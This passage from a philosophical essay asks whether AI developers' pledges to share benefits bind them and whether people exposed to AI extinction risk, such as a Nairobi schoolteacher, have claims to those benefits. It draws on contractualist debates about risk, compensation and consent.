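A developer without a promisee is still at a disadvantage, because no one can release it from its pledge. As Liberman observes, when a promisee releases a promisor, nothing remains of the obligation, whereas a promise that is merely outweighed can leave the promisor with something to make up for. The developer has to judge for itself whether its reasons for breaking the pledge are good enough, and outsiders may well distrust its judgement when it has money at stake. Aquinas raised a similar worry about people who vow to fast. In New Advent's translation, he warns that "man is easily mistaken in judging of matters concerning himself", and advises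 them to let a superior decide whether to keep the vow.

A developer could adopt a version of this arrangement by naming an independent body in its pledge. The body could cancel a commitment that had become harmful or pointless, or replace it with another. Since the body would not be the promisee, it could not release the developer from a commitment as a favour.

The developer would have to decide how much to publish about the grounds for cancelling a pledge. Leib recounts that the Talmudic rabbis worked out many ways to annul vows, then at some point discouraged people from studying the subject, partly because people who knew all the loopholes might take vows less seriously. A company's lawyers might also use a published list of grounds. But without one, outsiders could not check whether the body had a proper reason for letting the company change course.

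## Whether being exposed to risk gives people a claim to the pledged benefits

The schoolteacher in Nairobi might have a claim to a share in the benefits of AI even if no developer has validly promised her one. She bears part of the risk, and people who endanger others often owe them something for it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She will share the danger if someone builds a machine far more intelligent than any human, so they think fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. They propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. The principle matters most where the victims could not be compensated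 afterwards, for instance because they would be dead.

Their principle is advice to policymakers who care about fairness. It takes a longer argument to give the girl a claim of her own against a developer:

1. Each person has a claim that others not put her at serious risk without a justification she could not reasonably reject.
2. A developer that puts everyone at risk offers future benefits as part of its justification.
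3. If the developer withholds the benefits from someone, its justification to her fails.
4. So the developer wrongs her.

The girl doesn't need to have heard of the developer, believed it or accepted anything. The argument would therefore give a claim to the farmer, whom Scanlon's and Gilbert's theories of promising leave out.

### The claim not to be put at risk

The first premise extends Scanlon's contractualism to acts that may harm people but probably won't. On the philosopher Rahul Kumar's account, as *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* summarises it, the wrong has a victim because one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone to whom he owes a justification. If a developer could give its investors a justification for a risk but could not give the schoolteacher one, it would wrong her in particular.

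Almost everything people do carries some risk to others, so contractualists need a way to tell which risks a person could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) compares two answers using a case about air travel, in which ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm.

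Ex ante contractualists, such as Johann Frick, compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be hurt. On their view, Jeb could not reasonably reject air travel, because he faced only a tiny risk, whereas travellers would certainly lose a great deal if nobody could fly. Ex post contractualists compare the burdens that people will foreseeably end up with. On their view, someone in Jeb's position could reasonably reject air travel, because about ten people will suffer injuries like his, and losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday.

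Such a veto would rule out much of modern life. Compensation weakens the veto, because Jeb would have much less to object to if he received enough to make up for his injury. Kumar takes the ex ante side but also thinks a principle permitting aviation should require due care and give anyone hurt a claim to compensation.

Nobody could compensate the victims of human extinction, and they would all die together. Suppose a project gives each of 8.3 billion people a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If the chances are independent, about 8.3 million people will die, and ex post contractualists would forbid the project. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies together, the expected number of deaths is the same, but most likely nobody will die. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if at least one person is almost certain to suffer it, and allows that even ex post contractualists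 might discount less likely harms. They would then be more lenient about risking the whole species than about a technology that kills one person in a thousand, which is hard to accept. A better view would count the danger itself as a burden on each person. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, by Suikkanen, proposes counting it alongside the harms that people actually suffer.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that danger is a burden even if no harm follows, because it takes away safe options. According to Kenneth Simons's Jotwell review of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk*, he compares danger to a trap, which takes away the option of safely stepping where it lies, whether or not anyone steps there. Simons objects with the case of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could kill the patient at any time, but nothing he chooses to do makes that more likely, so it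 hasn't made any of his options less safe than the others. The risk of extinction from AI is like the sponge, because the schoolteacher can't avoid it by staying at home. She can still object to it simply because it might kill her.

Oberdiek also replies to the worry that his theory forbids too much. He argues that Amish farmers don't use modern transport, but they benefit from a general permission to do things that are about as risky, and could not reasonably reject that permission. This reply works for aviation, but it doesn't help AI developers, because nobody needs a general permission to risk human extinction in order to farm, travel or run a school.

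People disagree about how much risk is acceptable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, notes that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

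So the first premise seems sound, and a risk of even 1 in 1,000 that everyone dies is serious enough for it to apply.

### What developers offer as a justification

OpenAI came close to the second premise in its post about preparing for AGI. After warning of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption, it wrote that "because the upside of AGI is so great" it did not think society could or should stop development forever. OpenAI treated the size of the benefits as a reason to accept the danger, but it did not say that the danger was acceptable only if everyone got a share. It listed its wish for people to share the benefits "widely and fairly" and its wish to get through massive risks as separate principles.

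OpenAI has since kept the benefits and the risks separate. Its public policy agenda of June 2026 lists universal prosperity and resilience, which covers new risks, as separate principles. In the April 2026 statement of principles, Altman says OpenAI may at times have to give up "some empowerment for more resilience". That trade gives people less of a benefit to make them safer, whereas the argument requires a developer that offers people benefits in exchange for being less safe.

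Anthropic's policy aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs for the world at large. This does treat benefits as a justification for risk, but the schoolteacher can still lose overall when the world gains. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei discusses the risks separately from the benefits and gives a reason for going ahead that doesn't depend on who gains. He argues that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. On its own, this is a poor justification to the people at risk. If two drivers race each other through a village, neither can justify the danger to the villagers by saying that the other is racing too.

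The developers' words therefore support only the weaker premise that the size of the benefits is part of their case for going ahead. The argument can still work, because contractualists ask which justification would be good enough, whatever the developer said. If the schoolteacher could reasonably reject any principle that let a company endanger her for other people's profit, the company owes her a share, but it would owe her just as much if it had never made a pledge.

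### If the benefits never reach her

The case for accepting the risk can depend almost entirely on whether a person gets the benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would lead to medicine that raised this to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. At that level of risk, the remaining 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of about 40 years, the same as without superintelligence.

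Suppose the actual risk is 10%. If the schoolteacher will get the medicine, the launch raises her life expectancy from 40 years to 1,260. If she can't afford it, and nothing else changes for her, the launch lowers it to 36. A developer that relied on Bostrom's argument and then priced her out of the medicine would have no justification left to offer her, so the third premise looks right in this case.

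It doesn't follow that she must actually receive the medicine. If the risk is 10%, a 1 in 300 chance of getting it is enough to bring her life expectancy back to 40 years. A developer could treat fewer than 30 million people, chosen by lot from the whole world, and tell everyone else that they had a fair chance. A developer that had always meant to sell the medicine only to the rich couldn't say even that, because her chance would have been close to zero from the start.

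A critic could reject the third premise altogether and argue that the schoolteacher's claim is to be free of the risk. On this view, a company can't turn that into a claim to medicine or money by announcing what it intends to pay. Suppose a man stores fireworks in the cellar of a block of flats and tells the other residents that he will hold a party for them. If he cancels the party, their main complaint is still about the fireworks, and they would have had that complaint even if he had held it.

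This is right about risks that no benefit could justify. If a new model is that dangerous, the developer wrongs people by building it, and sharing the profits afterwards is at best a way to make amends. The third premise is also false of risks that may be imposed without compensation. For example, Jeb could not veto air travel, although he gained nothing from it.

Some risks fall between these, and a developer may impose them only if it shares the gains. For example, a quarry company may want to blast near a village. The villagers could reasonably reject a principle that let it blast just for its own profit, but not one that also required it to pipe clean water to their homes. Before the blasting, they have a claim that the company either stay away or lay the pipes. Once it has blasted, it can respect that claim only by laying the pipes. A claim to be free of a risk can thus become a claim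 to a benefit, even though nobody agreed to an exchange.

Being exposed to a risk gives people a claim to whatever makes the risk justifiable to them, which may be more or less than the developer pledged. The villagers would still have a claim to the pipes if the company had pledged each household only a bucket of water. But if the company had pledged a swimming pool in addition to the pipes, the danger would not give them a claim to the pool.

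### A risk and a benefit worth $10,000 each

Suppose a project exposes the schoolteacher to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. If her life is valued at $10 million, the risk costs her $10,000. The developer has said it will pay everyone $50,000 if the project makes enough money, and she has a 20% chance of being paid. That chance is also worth $10,000, so by this calculation the expected payment equals the cost of the risk.

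The 20% could be the product of two probabilities, perhaps a 40% chance that the project makes the money and a 50% chance that the developer then chooses to pay. The first depends on luck and engineering, but the second is up to the developer.

| | Chance | Amount | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | −$10,000 |
| Payment, if the developer pays only when it chooses to | 20% | $50,000 | +$10,000 |
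| Payment, if the developer pays whenever it can | 40% | $50,000 | +$20,000 |

A claim would not make the developer any more honest, so what she could actually expect might stay at $10,000. But it would change what the developer owed her. She could complain if the project succeeded and the developer kept everything, but not if the project lost money. The developer could not reply that she had only ever had a 20% chance of being paid. Similarly, a lottery company can't refuse to pay a winner by arguing that it often cheats and priced the ticket accordingly.

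How much she could claim depends on the basis for her claim. If the developer validly promised her the money, it owes her $50,000. If her claim rests only on the risk she bears, and breaking even is enough to justify the project to her, it owes her only $25,000, since a 40% chance of $25,000 is worth $10,000.

But breaking even may not be enough. A man who takes $100 from a colleague's purse and leaves lottery tickets worth $100 has still stolen from her, because it was up to her whether to make the swap. The price of $10 million has the same problem. Economists often work out such figures from the extra pay that people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, but the schoolteacher, unlike those workers, didn't agree to the extra risk.

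Two offers with the same expected value can also differ in how well they justify a risk. Endörfer imagines a scheme that pays $500,000 to each person injured by falling debris, enough to compensate fully for the injury. An alternative scheme pays everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and gives the injured nothing more. For someone with a one in a million risk of injury, each scheme has an expected value of 50 cents, so ex ante contractualists seem to have no reason to prefer the first. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, injured and in hospital, that he had already received his 50 cents.

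One reply is that people dislike large losses and would insist on the insurance. Endörfer answers that a big enough payment in advance, say $10,000 each, would persuade most of them to go without it, and that Jeb would still have far less than he lost through his injury. Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. But if that duty only covers getting him to hospital, it leaves him without a prosthetic arm or his lost income. If it covers everything, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage.

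The pledged benefits of AI resemble neither of Endörfer's schemes, because the developer would pay only survivors, after the danger had passed. If the project killed the schoolteacher, she would get nothing, and if it killed everyone, the developer would never have to pay. Ex post contractualists would reject the trade in any case where deaths are foreseeable. As Zameska explains, they consider the full value of an outcome regardless of how probable it is, so they would compare a death with a payment of $50,000 and give the death more weight.

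### Whether tolerating AI counts as agreeing to it

The developer might reply that the public agreed by letting it continue, since people use its products and governments that could have stopped it have not. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguish explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent in judging how societies govern AI. Nobody has asked the schoolteacher for explicit consent, so the developer would have to rely on tacit or hypothetical consent.

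Tacit consent means agreeing by one's conduct, as a diner agrees to pay by ordering from the menu. It requires a real opportunity to refuse. David Hume made this point against philosophers who said that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He wrote that one might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, although he can leave only by jumping into the sea. The schoolteacher has even less opportunity to refuse, because giving up AI would lose her its advantages without reducing her risk.

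Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He is right that people also die while they wait, about 170,000 a day. But surgeons ask for permission first, and one who operated on a competent man without it would wrong him even if the operation greatly improved his prospects. Bostrom also grants that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than the young and comfortable do.

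Häggström starts from a similar thought, comparing Altman with a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing his passengers. The driver at least asks them, whereas Altman has asked hardly any of the people whose lives OpenAI may be risking. But unlike a surgeon, a developer can't leave out the people who refuse. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who sees a dilemma in extending informed consent to large projects. If each person has a veto, almost nothing that affects many people can go ahead, and if they don't, the procedure can't properly be called informed consent. Häggström concludes that developers need collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like this has happened. Even if Americans held such an election, the schoolteacher couldn't vote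 in it.

Holding back could instead count as reliance, as it did for the official who shelved her draft rule after a lobbyist showed her a pledge. But this covers few of the people at risk. Their government must have been able to make the rule, and must have dropped it because of the pledge rather than for fear of losing jobs or falling behind China. Kenya's government could restrict the sale of a model in Kenya but could not stop a company from training it in California, so the schoolteacher and her government have mostly held back because they had no choice.

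If a developer defends the risk by saying that society chose to go ahead in view of the benefits, it has to accept that the benefits were a condition of that choice, and it can't later treat them as a gift. This argument applies only to developers that use that defence, but it doesn't require anyone to have actually consented.

Hypothetical consent is closer to what contractualists have in mind. They ask whether people could reasonably reject a principle, and Jeb's case shows that a risk can pass this test although nobody asked him. So the lack of consent doesn't make every AI project wrong, but the developer can't set the terms alone. Two people striking a bargain can agree to any terms, even poor ones, whereas a company that imposes a risk on strangers has to offer terms that none of them could reasonably refuse.

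### Owing people what they are not entitled to

The argument concludes that the developer wrongs the schoolteacher, but it's less clear that she could claim the benefits as hers. R. Jay Wallace's view would make it easy to infer that she has such a claim, because he argues in *The Moral Nexus* (2019) that all moral obligations are owed to individuals. In *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation*, Attie-Picker quotes Wallace's description of these obligations as "directed duties that correspond to claims on the part of individuals".

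If Wallace is right, a developer owes each of its moral obligations to somebody. It owes whatever it must do about the risk to the people who bear that risk, and if its pledge is morally binding, somebody has a claim that the developer keep it. His view doesn't settle who has that claim, and it could be only the donors and staff whom the developer reassured in person. Wallace's view also conflicts with Darwall's argument that a person who has made two incompatible promises has an overall obligation that she owes to neither promisee.

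Attie-Picker disputes the other half of Wallace's view, that an obligation to someone always gives that person an entitlement. To be entitled to something is to have authority over it. For example, a woman can demand her bowling shoes back from a friend who borrowed them, however well they fit him. A promise gives the promisee this kind of authority over the promised act, but in Attie-Picker's view other obligations do not.

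In one of Attie-Picker's examples, a couple have agreed that the wife cooks on Tuesdays. One Tuesday the wife, a paediatrician, rings from the hospital during an emergency to ask her husband to make dinner. He is entitled to his evening off, so she can't demand that he cook. Yet he may well have an obligation to her to do it. If he refuses for no good reason, she can blame him and say that he should have done it for her sake. Attie-Picker says much the same about a hungry man who asks a passer-by for a sandwich that the passer-by owns and isn't going to eat.

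A defender of Wallace could reply that the wife does have a claim to reasonable help in an emergency, regardless of whose turn it is to cook, and that a starving man can demand food from someone who has plenty. The second reply is more convincing. It would be odd for the wife to insist on dinner as her right, and just as odd for her husband to think he owed her nothing.

The schoolteacher is in a stronger position than either of them, because the developer has put her in danger. Her life belongs to her at least as much as the shoes belong to their owner, so she can demand whatever it takes to justify risking it. In the example, that was $25,000, if breaking even was enough to justify the risk. Any further profits are more like the sandwich: they belong to the company, but it may have an obligation to her to share them if it has far more than it can use and she has very little. She could ask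 for that money and blame the company for refusing, but she could not demand it unless the company had validly promised it to her.
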